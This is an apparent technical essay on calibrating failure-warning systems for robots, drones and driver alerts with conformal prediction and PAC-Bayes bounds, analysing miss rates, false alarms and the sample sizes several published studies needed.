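Luo and colleagues computed the variance of the measured miss rate over 100 random splits of the Lyft driving data, with about 50 calibration failures. All the variances were below 0.003, and they concluded that users "need not be overly concerned about highly correlated failures", provided that the test cases themselves are not highly correlated.

A variance of a percentage is hard to judge by eye. The table converts each one to a standard deviation, in percentage points:

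| Target miss rate | Reported variance | Standard deviation | Expected from the sample sizes alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.00096 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| 4% | 0.0019 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| 6% | 0.0014 | 3.7 | 4.6 |
| 8% | 0.0023 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| 10% | 0.0024 | 4.9 | 5.9 |

The standard deviation is larger than the target when the target is 2%, and still more than half the target at 6%, so "low" understates it.

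Part of the spread comes from the test set, not the warning systems. A system with a true miss rate of 2% may miss none, one or three of 50 test failures by chance. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) shows that the measured rate follows a beta-binomial distribution, which is wider than the Beta distribution of the true rate, especially when the test set is small. The calibration and test sets in the Lyft experiment were the same size, so the test set should also have contained about 50 failures. If it did, chance in the test set accounts for about half of the variance. The true miss rates of the calibrated systems would then have a standard deviation of roughly 2 percentage points at a 2% target and 3 at a 6% target, which is smaller than the measured spread but still large relative to the targets.

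The last column of the table gives the standard deviation of the beta-binomial distribution for 50 calibration and 50 test failures, calculated for the corrected version of Algorithm 1 without any driving data. The reported values are about the same size and scatter around them, as expected from only 100 splits. The reported variance is even lower at the 6% target than at the 4% target.

The agreement is expected from the random split alone. When 100 failures are split randomly into calibration and test sets of 50, a 2% target puts the threshold at the highest calibration score, and the system misses any test failure that scores above it. Half of the time, the highest-scoring of the 100 failures lands in the calibration set, and the system catches every test failure. But in about 12% of splits, the three highest-scoring failures all land in the test set, so the measured miss rate is 6% or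 more. These probabilities don't depend on the robot or its task, and would be the same if the scores were random numbers.

Because of the shuffling, we can use the variances and the average miss rates to check the code, but not to tell whether misses on the road are correlated. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* recommends this kind of comparison and warns that if the simulated and measured averages don't match, there is probably a mistake in the implementation.

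### One driver and a whole fleet

Luo and colleagues argue that the average guarantee is good enough for an individual driver, because most drivers will never have more than one collision, so it doesn't matter to them whether misses are correlated. A driver who knows nothing about how the calibration went can reasonably put the chance of a missed warning at 3.2%.

They concede that the guarantee may be less reassuring to a company with a large fleet. Suppose the company's cars would get into 1,000 dangerous situations a year and all use one threshold, set at the highest of 30 recorded scores. The company should expect about 32 misses a year, but the chance of more than 50 is about 21%, and the chance of more than 100 is about 4%, because the 30 scores may have produced a poor threshold. If misses were independent events with a probability of 3.2% each, the chance of more than 50 would be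 around one in a thousand. With a poor threshold, the company should expect the same excess of misses every year until someone changes it.

Missed warnings can be correlated for two reasons. The first is that the test data are correlated, which Luo and colleagues say makes correlated misses unavoidable. For example, fog can cause prediction errors in a hundred cars at once, and no choice of threshold will make those failures independent. The second is that all the cars share a threshold, which correlates their misses even when the failures themselves are independent, as *Universal distribution* points out. This second correlation comes from the small calibration set, and the engineer can reduce it by recording more failures.

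A formula in the proof in *Universal distribution* gives the size of the effect. With 30 calibration failures and the threshold at the highest score, the first failure in service is a miss with probability 1/31, or 3.2%. If it is a miss, the probability for the next failure is 2/32, or 6.3%, and after two misses in a row it is 3/33, or 9.1%. In general, the probability is the number of misses so far plus 1, divided by the number of failures so far plus 31. A fleet operator could use this to update the estimate during service. After 3 misses in 20 failures, for example, it would be 4/51, or 7.8%. But the failures are hard to count, because those that warnings prevented aren't in the log.

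A fleet operator can probably also obtain a per-system guarantee more easily. Suppose ten depots have 30 recorded failures each. If each depot sets its own threshold at its highest score, the average miss rate is 3.2%, but two of the ten could easily have a rate above 5%. If the depots pool their 300 failures, the operator can set a shared threshold at the ninth-highest score. The average miss rate is then 3.0%, and with more than 95% confidence the shared system misses at most 5% of failures. Pooling assumes that failures at all ten depots come from the same distribution, or at least that future failures will come from the depots in equal proportions.

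Luo and colleagues also mention insurance as a way to reduce the risk for users who can't tolerate many misses at once. Insurance might cover the cost of a year with many misses, but it wouldn't reduce the number of crashes.

### Bounding both error rates with PAC-Bayes theory

Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022) used a different method to obtain a per-system guarantee in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*. They train a neural network to predict from camera images whether a robot is about to fail, and bound both its miss rate and its false-alarm rate. The robot's policy can be a black box. The training environments, such as obstacle courses for a drone, must be drawn independently from the distribution that the robot will meet later. Images within a run depend on one another, but each run counts as a single data point. The network makes an error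 if it raises no alarm during a failed run or any alarm during a successful one.

The theory behind it, PAC-Bayes, applies to a probability distribution over networks instead of a single network. The steps are:

1. Train a starting distribution, which consists of a bell curve for each weight in the network, on one set of environments.
2. Adjust the distribution on a second set of N environments. The training minimises an upper bound on the future error, which is the error on these N environments plus √( (D + ln(2√N/delta)) / (2N) ). Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the distribution has moved from its starting point. Memorising the N environments would require a large move, so the bound penalises it.
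3. In use, draw a network at random from the final distribution. The bound holds, with probability 1 − delta over the N environments, for the average over these draws.

As in conformal prediction on pooled data, a bound on the overall error can hold even if the predictor misses every failure. In a toy problem from Farid and colleagues, a failure occurs when the sum of a visible number and a hidden number exceeds a limit. If failures make up 12.5% of cases or fewer, the predictor with the lowest overall error never predicts one, even with unlimited data. Farid and colleagues therefore derive a second bound, on a weighted sum of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate. Putting all the weight on one rate gives a bound on that rate alone.

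For the drone, they used 10,000 simulated environments for the starting distribution and another 10,000 for the adjustment. For a robot arm that picks up mugs, they used 5,000 and 5,000. The bounds on the overall error, which adds missed failures and false alarms as shares of all runs, were fairly tight:

| Task | Runs that fail | Bound on overall error | Measured in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
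| Drone, random obstacles | 25.3% | 12.8% | 10.1% |
| Drone, hidden obstacles | 51.4% | 15.4% | 12.5% |
| Mugs, best policy | 12.4% | 8.7% | 5.8% |
| Mugs, middle policy | 22.3% | 13.0% | 10.1% |
| Mugs, worst policy | 48.5% | 14.2% | 11.8% |

Farid and colleagues also varied the weight on misses and computed separate bounds for the two error rates. They report that the rates measured on another 20,000 drone environments closely matched these bounds.

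They then flew a real drone 15 times in each setting. When the predictor stopped the drone, they repeated the flight without the predictor to see whether the drone would have crashed. The predictor caught all 11 failures and raised 3 false alarms. Even if we pool the two settings, the exact calculation above shows only that the miss rate is below about 24%, at 95% confidence. With the mugs and the middle policy, the overall error in 30 real trials was 13.3%, slightly above the bound of 13.0%. Farid and colleagues suggest that the small number of trials, or differences between simulated and real camera images, could explain this.

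In the same paper, Farid and colleagues compare their method with the conformal approach of Luo and colleagues on the toy problem. The conformal predictors met a 5% target on average, but many individual predictors did not, as the Beta distribution implies. Farid and colleagues conclude that reducing the share of bad predictors is "non-trivial" in conformal prediction, and that a version with high-probability guarantees is computationally intractable except in very simple settings. This is mistaken for a threshold on a single score. Vovk's result was available in 2012, and applying it means recording enough failures and picking a higher rank. The impossibility results they cite seem to be about a harder requirement, a guarantee for each individual situation.

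Ranking scores also requires much less data to bound the miss rate alone. The separate bounds of Farid and colleagues include a term that depends on how common the rarer outcome is. With 10,000 environments, a failure rate of 25% and delta at 5%, this term adds at least 5.5 percentage points, so the formula can't certify a miss rate of 5% even for a perfect predictor. An engineer who had already trained a network on other data could use the roughly 2,500 failures in those environments to set its alarm threshold. The network could miss about 106 of them, or 4.2%, and still have a per-system guarantee of 5% at 95% confidence. The PAC-Bayes method needs more data, but its guarantee covers the training of the network as well as the threshold, and it also bounds false alarms.

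Both approaches are harder to apply when failures are rare. Farid and colleagues tested policies that failed in at least 12% of runs, and they describe policies with a 99.9% success rate as an open problem that may require a very large number of samples. At a failure rate of 12.5%, a team needs about 470 runs to record 59 failures. At 0.1%, it needs about 59,000 runs, or about 19,000 if it only needs the average guarantee.

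## Choosing the predicted safety score and counting false alarms

The number of recorded failures determines which miss rate an engineer can guarantee. It has less influence on false alarms, which depend mainly on the predicted safety score.

Luo and colleagues accept any function of the prediction as a score, because the rank argument works even for a useless one. But the function also determines how safe situations score, and therefore how many of them cause false alarms. Calibration puts the threshold near the top of the failure scores, and the system warns in every safe situation that scores at or below it. Suppose the threshold in the driver alert is 11 metres, because one recorded failure had a predicted distance of 11 metres. If the model predicts 11 metres or less in a tenth of safe situations, the false-alarm rate is 10%.

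The number of false alarms also depends only on the order of the scores. Squaring the predicted distance, or correcting a network's overconfident probabilities with an increasing function, changes the threshold but not which situations trigger warnings. To reduce false alarms at a given miss rate, the engineer needs a score that orders the situations better.

### Overlap and caution

Some false alarms occur because some safe situations look as dangerous as some failures. A threshold could separate safe situations from failures perfectly if their score distributions didn't overlap, but not at all if the distributions were identical. Luo and colleagues expect most real systems to lie in between. Other false alarms occur because few failures have been recorded, so the system has to warn more often than it would if the engineer knew the distribution of failure scores.

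An invented example shows the size of each effect. Suppose that the scores of failures and of safe situations follow bell curves of equal width, with centres four standard deviations apart. For a 5% target, the direct rule gives these averages over calibration sets:

| Calibration failures | Threshold | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | always warns | 0% | 100% |
| 19 | highest score | 5.0% | 3.0% |
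| 30 | highest score | 3.2% | 4.1% |
| 39 | second-highest | 5.0% | 1.7% |
| 99 | fifth-highest | 5.0% | 1.2% |
| unlimited | 95th percentile | 5.0% | 0.9% |

With 19 failures, the average miss rate is the same as with unlimited data, but false alarms are three times as common. The highest of 19 scores varies a lot between calibration sets, and when it is unusually high, many safe situations fall below the threshold. Calibrating on more failures removes this excess but can't bring the false alarm rate below 0.9%. That minimum would be 8.8% if the centres were only three standard deviations apart, and 36% if they were two apart. Only a better score or a better prediction model can lower it.

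Luo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they varied the number of failures in nuScenes. With few failures, they could not keep both the target miss rate and the false-alarm rate low. When they lowered the target miss rate in proportion to 1/M, the false-alarm rate stayed low and roughly flat.

### False alarms in the driving tests

The driver alert's weighted distance on the Trajectron++ paths is a Mahalanobis distance, which rescales space along chosen directions before measuring. Luo and colleagues scaled the direction of travel by the car's speed and the sideways direction by 1 metre, about half a car's width. If this means dividing by those amounts, then at 10 metres per second a car 20 metres ahead scores 2, the same as a car 2 metres to the side.

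On nuScenes, the false-alarm rate averaged well below 1% over the random splits. Luo and colleagues describe the Lyft results as qualitatively similar and expect a predictor trained on industry-sized datasets to do even better.

The nuScenes figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The calibration split has only 105 scenes, so with one trajectory per scene, the 50 to 70 calibration failures would be half to two-thirds of all cases. The limit f0 was 25 in most of these tests, so a car passing 24 metres to the side probably counted as a failure. At the same failure rate, the 255 scenes outside the Trajectron++ training set would contain only about 85 to 135 safe trajectories. Zero alarms in 110 safe trajectories would show only that the false-alarm rate is below 2.7%, at 95% confidence.

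The Lyft test is closer to ordinary driving. With f0 at 3.5, roughly 50 of the roughly 2,400 scenes in its calibration split were failures, or about 2%.

Safe situations are easy to record, so a team can measure its false-alarm rate far more precisely than its miss rate. If 299 independent safe situations produce no alarms, the team can say with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 situations with no alarms. The team should leave out any situations used to train the score.

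The false-alarm rate also depends on the mix of safe situations. Suppose a system never beeps on an empty road but beeps in 10% of safe situations in dense traffic. Its false-alarm rate is 1% if a tenth of safe situations involve dense traffic, and 5% if half of them do. Almost any safety score will therefore have a low false-alarm rate on a test set made up mostly of empty roads.

The false alarm rate also gives every alarm in a safe situation the same weight. If the limit is 2 metres, a beep before a car passes at 2.1 metres counts as much as a beep on an empty road, though few drivers would mind the first one.

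### Grasping, and a score made of noise

For the grasping experiment, Luo and colleagues used DexNet 4.0, a collection of simulated grasps, and scored each grasp by a neural network's estimate of its probability of success. The miss rate matched the target each time. The false-alarm rate was 11% when the target miss rate was 5%, and 4% when it was 10%.

The attempts were simulated and half of them were used for calibration, so there were probably enough failures that the extra caution required for a small sample added almost no false alarms. If so, the 11% false alarm rate comes from overlap between the scores of good and failed grasps, and recording more attempts would not change it. Both results roughly fit a model in which the two sets of scores follow bell curves three standard deviations apart. If that pattern held for stricter targets, a target of missing only 1% of failures would cause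 false alarms on about a quarter of good grasps.

Luo and colleagues then degraded the score by mixing in random numbers between 0 and 1. They gave the noise a weight of 25%, then 50%, and then replaced the score with noise. The miss rate stayed within the bound every time, but the false-alarm rate rose at each step. With pure noise it was between 90% and 95%, depending on the target, because the system then warns at random. A 5% target therefore gives 95% false alarms, and a 10% target gives 90%.

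A test that confirms the miss rate is therefore no evidence that the score is any good. Random numbers would pass it too.

### Comparing scores at the same miss rate

In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) compared three scores for a simulated drone flying among obstacles unknown to its controller. The first was the distance from the drone's current state to the nearest recorded failure. The second used only safe flights and treated a state as dangerous if it was far from all of them. The third was the distance to the nearest failure minus the distance to the nearest safe state. All three kept within the miss bound, but the third raised the fewest false alarms at every target. The second did badly because a new flight can start far from any recorded one without being dangerous. Safe recordings can therefore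 help in building the score, even though they aren't used to set the threshold.

A simpler model can produce a better score than a more powerful one. For a drone that steers by camera, Feldman and colleagues tested several ways of summarising each image before measuring distances. One was principal component analysis, a classical method that keeps the directions in which the data vary most. With 100 safe flights to learn from, it led to fewer false alarms than a neural autoencoder or CLIP, a large pretrained image model. They expect that higher-capacity models may do better with more data.

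Two scores' false alarm rates are only comparable at the same miss rate. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* evaluates two fire detectors, in which a *high* score means danger. At a fixed confidence threshold of 0.25, YOLOv8n gave fewer false alarms than YOLOv5s (2.4% of images without fire or smoke, against 2.9%) but missed more fires (4.3% against 2.3%). When both had to meet a 5% miss target, YOLOv5s gave fewer false alarms (1.4% against 2.3%).

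The area under the ROC curve, a common summary of a score, can also hide large differences in false-alarm rates. For YOLOv5s, ignoring very small detections lowered the area only from 0.995 to 0.992, but it raised the false-alarm rate at a 1% miss target from 6.9% to 21.9%. Some of the hardest images show only a small, distant fire or a thin plume of smoke, and without the small detections the threshold had to drop almost to zero to catch them. The area averages over all thresholds, while a warning system uses a single threshold at the far end of the curve.

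In several of the missed images, YOLOv8n found nothing even at a confidence of 0.001. These images score zero, so any threshold that catches them triggers an alarm on every image. If they made up more than 1% of all fire images, the system would have to warn constantly to meet a 1% target.

### Newer measurements

Luo and colleagues used predictors available in 2022. Trajectron++ dates from 2020 and the grasping data from 2019, so the reported false-alarm rates may not apply to current systems.

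The 2026 fire study measured false alarms at fixed miss rates, though not on a robot. Across two detectors and three ways of computing the score, the false alarm rate ranged from 1.2% to 3.0% at a target miss rate of 5%, and from 6.7% to 21.9% at a target of 1%. The images without fire often show scenes that look like fire, such as fog in a forest, so false alarms might be less common with an ordinary camera.

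In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) monitor neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Their score comes from the network's internal activity, and high values mean danger. They count a failure as caught only if the alarm comes by the time the mistake becomes apparent. In simulated tasks of a familiar kind, one threshold setting caught 53% of failures in time, with false alarms in 9% of successful runs. Another caught 83%, with false alarms in 29%. Catching 95% in time would presumably cause even more false alarms.

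Podolinsky and colleagues also tried to guarantee limits on both error rates at once, using a procedure called Learn then Test. It uses the calibration data to find thresholds that meet both limits with 90% confidence, and returns none if no threshold qualifies. With false alarms limited to 40% of successful runs, the highest early-detection rate they could certify in at least half of their tests was 55%. With a limit of 10%, they could certify nothing. This is partly because the calibration sets were small, with 92 to 120 failures and 66 to 90 successes. At a certified limit of 20%, the measured false-alarm rate was about 10%.

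*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports a monitor that caught 99% of failures with 3% false alarms. But its alarms came a median of 10 steps after the failure began, which may be too late to prevent damage. On a physical robot, the best monitor chosen in advance caught 8 of 11 failures, a median of two seconds before the operator stopped the attempt. It also raised a false alarm in 1 of 8 successful attempts. With so few successes, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 47%, at 95% confidence.

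These monitors are hard to rank against the driver alert. A single alarm during a successful run counts as a false alarm, so longer runs give the monitor more chances to raise one. The studies also differ in how early a warning must come.

### How many warnings are right

When failures are rare, most warnings can be false alarms even if the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose 1 situation in 1,000 would end in failure, and a system catches 95% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 1%. In 100,000 situations, it would catch 95 of the 100 failures and also warn in 999 of the 99,900 safe situations. So 95 of its 1,094 warnings, or about 9%, would be correct. With the 11% false-alarm rate of the grasping experiment, 95 of 11,084 warnings would be correct, which is less than 1%.

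In general, if p is the share of situations that would end in failure, the share of warnings that are right is

p × detection rate / ( p × detection rate + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate )

For a system that catches 95% of failures:

| Situations that would fail | 0.1% false alarms | 1% false alarms | 11% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
| 1 in 50 | 95% | 66% | 15% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 49% | 9% | 0.9% |

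Catching more failures barely raises the share of warnings that are correct. If the system with a 1% false-alarm rate caught 99 of the 100 failures instead of 95, that share would rise only from 8.7% to 9.0%. For half of its warnings to be correct, the system would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%.

In a breathalyser example from *Measuring people's covariational reasoning in Bayesian situations*, raising the false-positive rate from 0% to 10% reduces the share of people testing positive who have been drinking from 100% to 50%.

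Podolinsky and colleagues use the same formula to turn their two guarantees into a lower bound on the share of alarms that are correct, and obtain 58% to 71%. A bound on misses alone can't provide this, because it doesn't limit false alarms. But about 58% of runs failed in the simulated tasks they used to compute the lower bound. If only 1 run in 1,000 failed, the same guarantees would give a lower bound of at most 0.2%. Any team that quotes such a bound should also give the failure rate.

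### How people respond to false alarms

People tend to respond less to a system that often gives false warnings, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* traces the problem to how engineers usually set alarms in safety-related work. To miss as little as possible, they make the alarms go off at the slightest deviation. Most of the alarms are then false, and operators can lose trust, react more slowly and respond to fewer of them.

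The evidence from driving is mixed. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (Song and Wolfe, 2026) cites repeated findings that false alarms reduce compliance, but also simulator studies in which drivers braked faster with warnings than without, even at false-alarm rates above 20%. If that 20% is the share of *warnings* that were false, as is common in such experiments, it is far below the 91% in the example with 1% false alarms. On real roads, only a small share of forward-collision warnings precede a near-collision, yet studies of police-reported crashes found that these systems reduce crash rates.

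The timing of a warning also matters. In an experiment by Song and Wolfe, 46 young drivers watched dashcam clips and indicated on which side a hazard appeared. When a beep came half a second before the hazard, they responded an average of 77 milliseconds after the hazard appeared, compared with 289 milliseconds when the beep and hazard coincided. Every clip contained a hazard, so the experiment didn't test false alarms. An earlier warning gives the driver more time, but the system has to predict further ahead. Its predictions will usually be less accurate, so the scores of safe situations and failures will overlap more.

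The bound on the miss rate covers only whether the system gives a warning, so a failure counts as caught even if no one responds. If an operator responds to 80% of the warnings, a system with a 5% miss rate leaves 24% of failures without a response. A stricter target can increase that share if the extra false alarms lead operators to ignore more warnings. In the grasping experiment, lowering the target from 10% to 5% raised the share of failures caught from 90% to 95%, but nearly tripled the false alarms. If operators then ignored one in every 19 warnings that they would otherwise have heeded, as many failures would go without a response as before.

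## Warning throughout a run from failures marked by a person

To calibrate the driver alert, Luo and colleagues need one formula to decide which recorded situations were failures and another to rank them. For some tasks, nobody can write such formulas. Feldman and colleagues give the examples of a surgical robot that has to be gentle with soft tissue and a drone flying near people who tolerate different speeds. In their method, which also provided the three drone scores in the previous section, a person watches the robot and stops any run that looks unsafe. The states in which the person stopped the robot are the calibration failures.

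An engineer runs the robot's policy many times, preferably in simulation, from starting states like those the robot will meet in service. A state is a list of numbers, which for the drone are its position, orientation and velocity. Each run ends when the robot reaches its goal, runs out of time, or the person stops it. Each failed run contributes only one state, so the calibration failures are independent if the runs are.

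The resulting bound covers only what the person would judge to be a failure, so the system may not warn about dangers the person overlooks. If two people disagree about what counts as a failure, Feldman and colleagues suggest calibrating a separate system on each person's failures and checking whether each system catches about the intended share of the other person's failures. If both do, the engineer can pool the data. Otherwise the robot can run both systems and warn when either does, which satisfies both people but adds false alarms.

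### The distance to the nearest recorded failure

The predicted safety score of a state x is its distance to the most similar calibration failure:

s(x) = smallest of d(x1, x), …, d(xM, x)

Here d can be any measure of how different two states are. A low score means danger, because the robot's state is much like one in which it failed before. To set the threshold r, the engineer computes the distance from each recorded failure to the nearest *other* recorded failure. The direct rule then sets r to the k-th smallest of these M distances, where k is (M + 1)(1 − epsilon), rounded up. The system warns whenever s(x) is at most r.

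Suppose a robot drives along a corridor and a person has stopped it at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 20 metres from the entrance. The distances from these failures to the nearest other failure are 1, 1, 2, 4 and 12 metres. For a target of one miss in three, k is 4 and the threshold is 4 metres, so the system warns from the entrance to 12 metres and from 16 to 24 metres. For a 20% target, k is 5 and the threshold rises to 12 metres, because the failure at 20 metres is that far from any other. The system then warns from the entrance to 32 metres.

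In two or more dimensions, with ordinary distance, the alarm region consists of balls of equal radius around the recorded failures.

### Why no failures have to be held out

The engineer has used the same five failures to define the score and to set the threshold, which normally makes the threshold too low. It would here too if each failure counted as its own nearest neighbour, because every distance would be zero. Leaving each failure out of its own comparison is enough to keep the guarantee. The proof compares this procedure with full conformal prediction, in which the new state joins the recorded ones:

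1. Add a new failure to the M recorded ones and measure each one's distance to its nearest neighbour among the other M. This treats all M + 1 failures alike. By exchangeability, the new failure's distance is at most the k-th smallest of the others with probability at least k/(M + 1), which is at least 1 − epsilon.
2. The engineer can't compute these distances in advance, because the new failure might be the nearest neighbour of a recorded one. But adding a point can only shorten the distance to a nearest neighbour, never lengthen it.
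3. The distances computed in advance are therefore at least as large as those in step 1, and so is their k-th smallest. The system warns whenever the full procedure would.

With nearest neighbours, then, the engineer doesn't have to refit anything for a new state, and can compute r once and store it.

The corridor shows the result at work. Suppose the next failure happens at 30 metres. Any of the six failures could equally well have been the new one:

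| New failure | Distance to nearest recorded failure | 4th-smallest distance | Warning? | 5th-smallest distance | Warning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 1 | 10 | yes | 10 | yes |
| 2 m | 1 | 10 | yes | 10 | yes |
| 4 m | 2 | 10 | yes | 10 | yes |
| 8 m | 4 | 10 | yes | 10 | yes |
| 20 m | 10 | 4 | no | 22 | yes |
| 30 m | 10 | 4 | no | 12 | yes |

With the 4th-smallest distance as the threshold, the system misses two in six, exactly the target of one in three. With the 5th-smallest, the target is one in six but the system misses none. The failures at 20 and 30 metres are each other's nearest neighbours, so they have the same score, and the system catches either both or neither. Because such pairs are common, the miss rate can fall further below the target than with an ordinary score. Feldman and colleagues prove that, if no two pairs of failures are equally far apart,

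epsilon − 2/(M + 1) ≤ average miss rate ≤ epsilon

With 25 failures and a 20% target, the average miss rate is between 12.3% and 20%.

This is still an average over calibration sets. In a simulation with 30 failures, Feldman and colleagues calibrated 1,000 systems, and the average was within the bounds while individual systems varied around it. The Beta distribution gives the spread for a score fixed in advance, but it does not directly apply when the score and the threshold depend on the same failures. An engineer who needs a guarantee for a single system could define the score with some of the failures and set the threshold with others, but the second group would need 59 failures for a 5% target at 95% confidence.

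### Subtracting the distance to safe states

In the previous section, the score that gave the fewest false alarms was the distance to the nearest failure minus the distance to the nearest safe state. Suppose the robot in the corridor has also been safe at 13 and 28 metres. The five recorded failures now score −11, −10, −7, −1 and 5, so the 4th-smallest score is −1. The system now warns in the first 10 metres and from 17 to 23.5 metres, which reduces the alarm region from 20 metres of corridor to 16.5.

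The proof still applies because the theorem allows any measure of difference. For a given state x, the distance to the nearest safe state is the same whichever failure x is compared with, so subtracting it from every distance d(xi, x) gives the same score and defines a new measure. Feldman and colleagues use squared distances, which give the alarm region flat sides that a path planner can easily treat as walls.

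The new measure isn't symmetric, and the lower bound on the average miss rate becomes epsilon − 1/(M + 1) − 1/M. The published proof of this bound seems to contain a mistake: it assumes that the new failure is no more likely than any other to be the nearest neighbour of certain recorded failures, even though it selects those failures for being far from the rest. The bound held in simulation and may well be true. It only limits how cautious the system can be, and the guarantee against misses doesn't depend on it.

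### From one state to a whole run

A monitor checks many states in each run, and successive states are far from independent. Feldman and colleagues avoid this problem with a short argument that starts from a run that ends in failure. The last state of such a run is the one in which the person would have stopped it.

1. The system misses the run only if it is silent in every state, including the last.
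2. The probability of silence in every state is therefore at most the probability of silence in the last state.
3. The last state is a new failure from the same distribution as the recorded ones, so the system is silent there with probability at most epsilon.

Only the last state has to be exchangeable with the calibration failures. The earlier states can depend on one another in any way, and checking them can only lower the miss rate.

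Under this argument, any alarm during a failed run counts as a success, even an irrelevant one, so a monitor that sounds an alarm at every take-off has a miss rate of zero. An alarm that sounds only in the failure state also counts, though it may then be too late to do anything.

### Placing the labels earlier

To guarantee some lead time, the person can stop runs as soon as trouble looks likely, or the engineer can mark an earlier state in the recording as the failure. The same group applied the second approach to test flights, in which pilots perform risky manoeuvres to measure how an aircraft behaves. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) simulated a pilot pushing the rudder for one second in one direction and then one second in the other. The aircraft's properties varied randomly between runs, and a run failed if the sideways acceleration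 reached 0.5 g.

Each calibration state came from 0.25 seconds before the failure. The argument for whole runs then applies up to that moment, so at most a fraction epsilon of failures occur without a warning at least 0.25 seconds earlier. A linear model fitted to safe runs used the aircraft's last three readings to predict its state 0.25 seconds ahead, and the nearest-neighbour score used the predicted state. Over 10 calibration sets of 50 failures each, tested on 500 runs, the average share of failures without a timely warning stayed below the target.

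Only one of the alternatives they tried, which used the predicted sideways acceleration itself as the score, gave fewer false alarms. Its measured miss rate was slightly above the target in places, which Feldman, Harp and colleagues attribute to averaging over only a few calibrations. So engineers should probably use a good safety score if they can write one down, and the nearest-neighbour score otherwise.

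A quarter of a second is very little time for a pilot. Drivers in Song and Wolfe's dashcam experiment took longer than that just to respond when the beep and the hazard came at the same time. The engineer can choose a longer lead time, but this usually causes more false alarms.

How early a label has to be depends on what the robot can do after the alarm. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) measured this for simulated robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models, the type of network that Podolinsky and colleagues monitored. They saved the simulator's state every few steps, restarted failed runs several times from each saved state, and counted how often the robot succeeded. For one model, OpenVLA-OFT, only 14 of 66 failed runs contained a state from which the robot had an estimated chance of success of at least one half if it carried on. When it could also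 use a scripted recovery move, such as freezing, letting go and pulling back, 34 runs did. The last such state came at a median of step 64 out of 220.

All these failures were time-outs at step 220, so an alarm at the failure state would count as a success under the whole-run guarantee but be useless. One monitor, which counts the time since the gripper last moved appreciably, raised its alarm at step 133 on average. An engineer could instead place the labels at the last recoverable state, but 32 of the 66 failures had no such state with either response.

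### False alarms over a whole run

Extra checks can't raise the miss rate, but each one is another chance of a false alarm. If a monitor made 100 independent checks in a safe run, with a 1% chance of a false alarm each time, it would interrupt 63% of safe runs. Successive states resemble one another, so the real figure would be lower, but the bound on misses does not limit it. (Detectors calibrated on successful runs have a remedy for this. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* describes one that sets its threshold from the highest danger score in each whole run.)

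A warning system may do more harm than good even if it interrupts only a few successful runs. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues consider a robot that stops after an alarm, resets and tries again. A correct alarm saves the rest of a run that would have failed, while a false one adds a reset and another attempt. With OpenVLA-OFT, which failed in 13.7% of runs, even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would do more harm than good if it reset more than 2.8% to 3.3% of successful runs. The monitor that watches for lack of progress detects failures late, so its limit was only 1.0%, but it interrupted 7.3% of successful runs.

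These limits depend on how long a reset is assumed to take, which Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues set at ten times the length of a typical successful run. If a reset took only as long as two such runs, their formula would allow the perfect detector a false-alarm rate of about 10%, but the progress monitor would still be worse than no monitor. Switching to the recovery script after an alarm, instead of resetting, cut the monitors' added time by a factor of 3 to 13, but on the two main test sets no monitor was clearly better than never intervening.

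### The chance of failing without a warning

The miss rate concerns only runs that fail. An operator may care more about the share of *all* runs that end in failure without a warning. If beta is the policy's failure rate,

Pr[ failure and no warning ] ≤ epsilon × beta

For a policy that crashes in 52% of runs and a target miss rate of 20%, the bound is 0.52 × 0.2, or 10.4% of all runs.

Feldman and colleagues also use the formula to choose epsilon. To keep unwarned failures below a share eta of all runs, the engineer estimates the failure rate beta from the recorded runs and sets epsilon to eta/beta. An error in this estimate changes the bound. If 52 of 100 recorded runs fail and eta is 5%, epsilon is 9.6%. With a true failure rate of 60%, the bound is then 5.8% instead of 5%.

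This makes rare failures less of an obstacle than they seemed with a fixed target miss rate. Guaranteeing a miss rate of epsilon requires at least 1/epsilon − 1 recorded failures. This equals beta/eta − 1 failures, which take about 1/eta − 1/beta runs to record. Keeping unwarned failures below 1% of runs requires 49 failures from a policy that fails half of the time, or about 98 runs, but only 9 failures from one that fails a tenth of the time, or about 90 runs. With so few failures, however, the threshold is the largest recorded distance, and false alarms may be frequent.

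### Tests on a simulated quadcopter

In the first set of tests, a simulated four-rotor drone flew towards the centre of a room with four obstacles that its controller had no information about. The controller used model predictive control, which plans a short path ahead, carries out the first step, then plans again. A run ended if the drone collided with something, so no person had to judge whether it had failed. The drone crashed in 52% of the recorded runs.

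Using 25 failures and a 20% target, Feldman and colleagues tried the warning system on 50 new runs and saw no collisions. If unwarned collisions had occurred at the bound of 10.4%, there would have been about five on average, and the chance of seeing none would have been 0.4%. The system probably did better than the bound because it had many chances to warn before the last state.

They then repeated the procedure 20 times, with 25 new failures each time and a test set of 500 runs. The average share of unwarned failures stayed below epsilon × beta for every target between 1/26 and 25/26. As in the driving tests, calibration and test runs came from the same source, so the theorem predicts this result.

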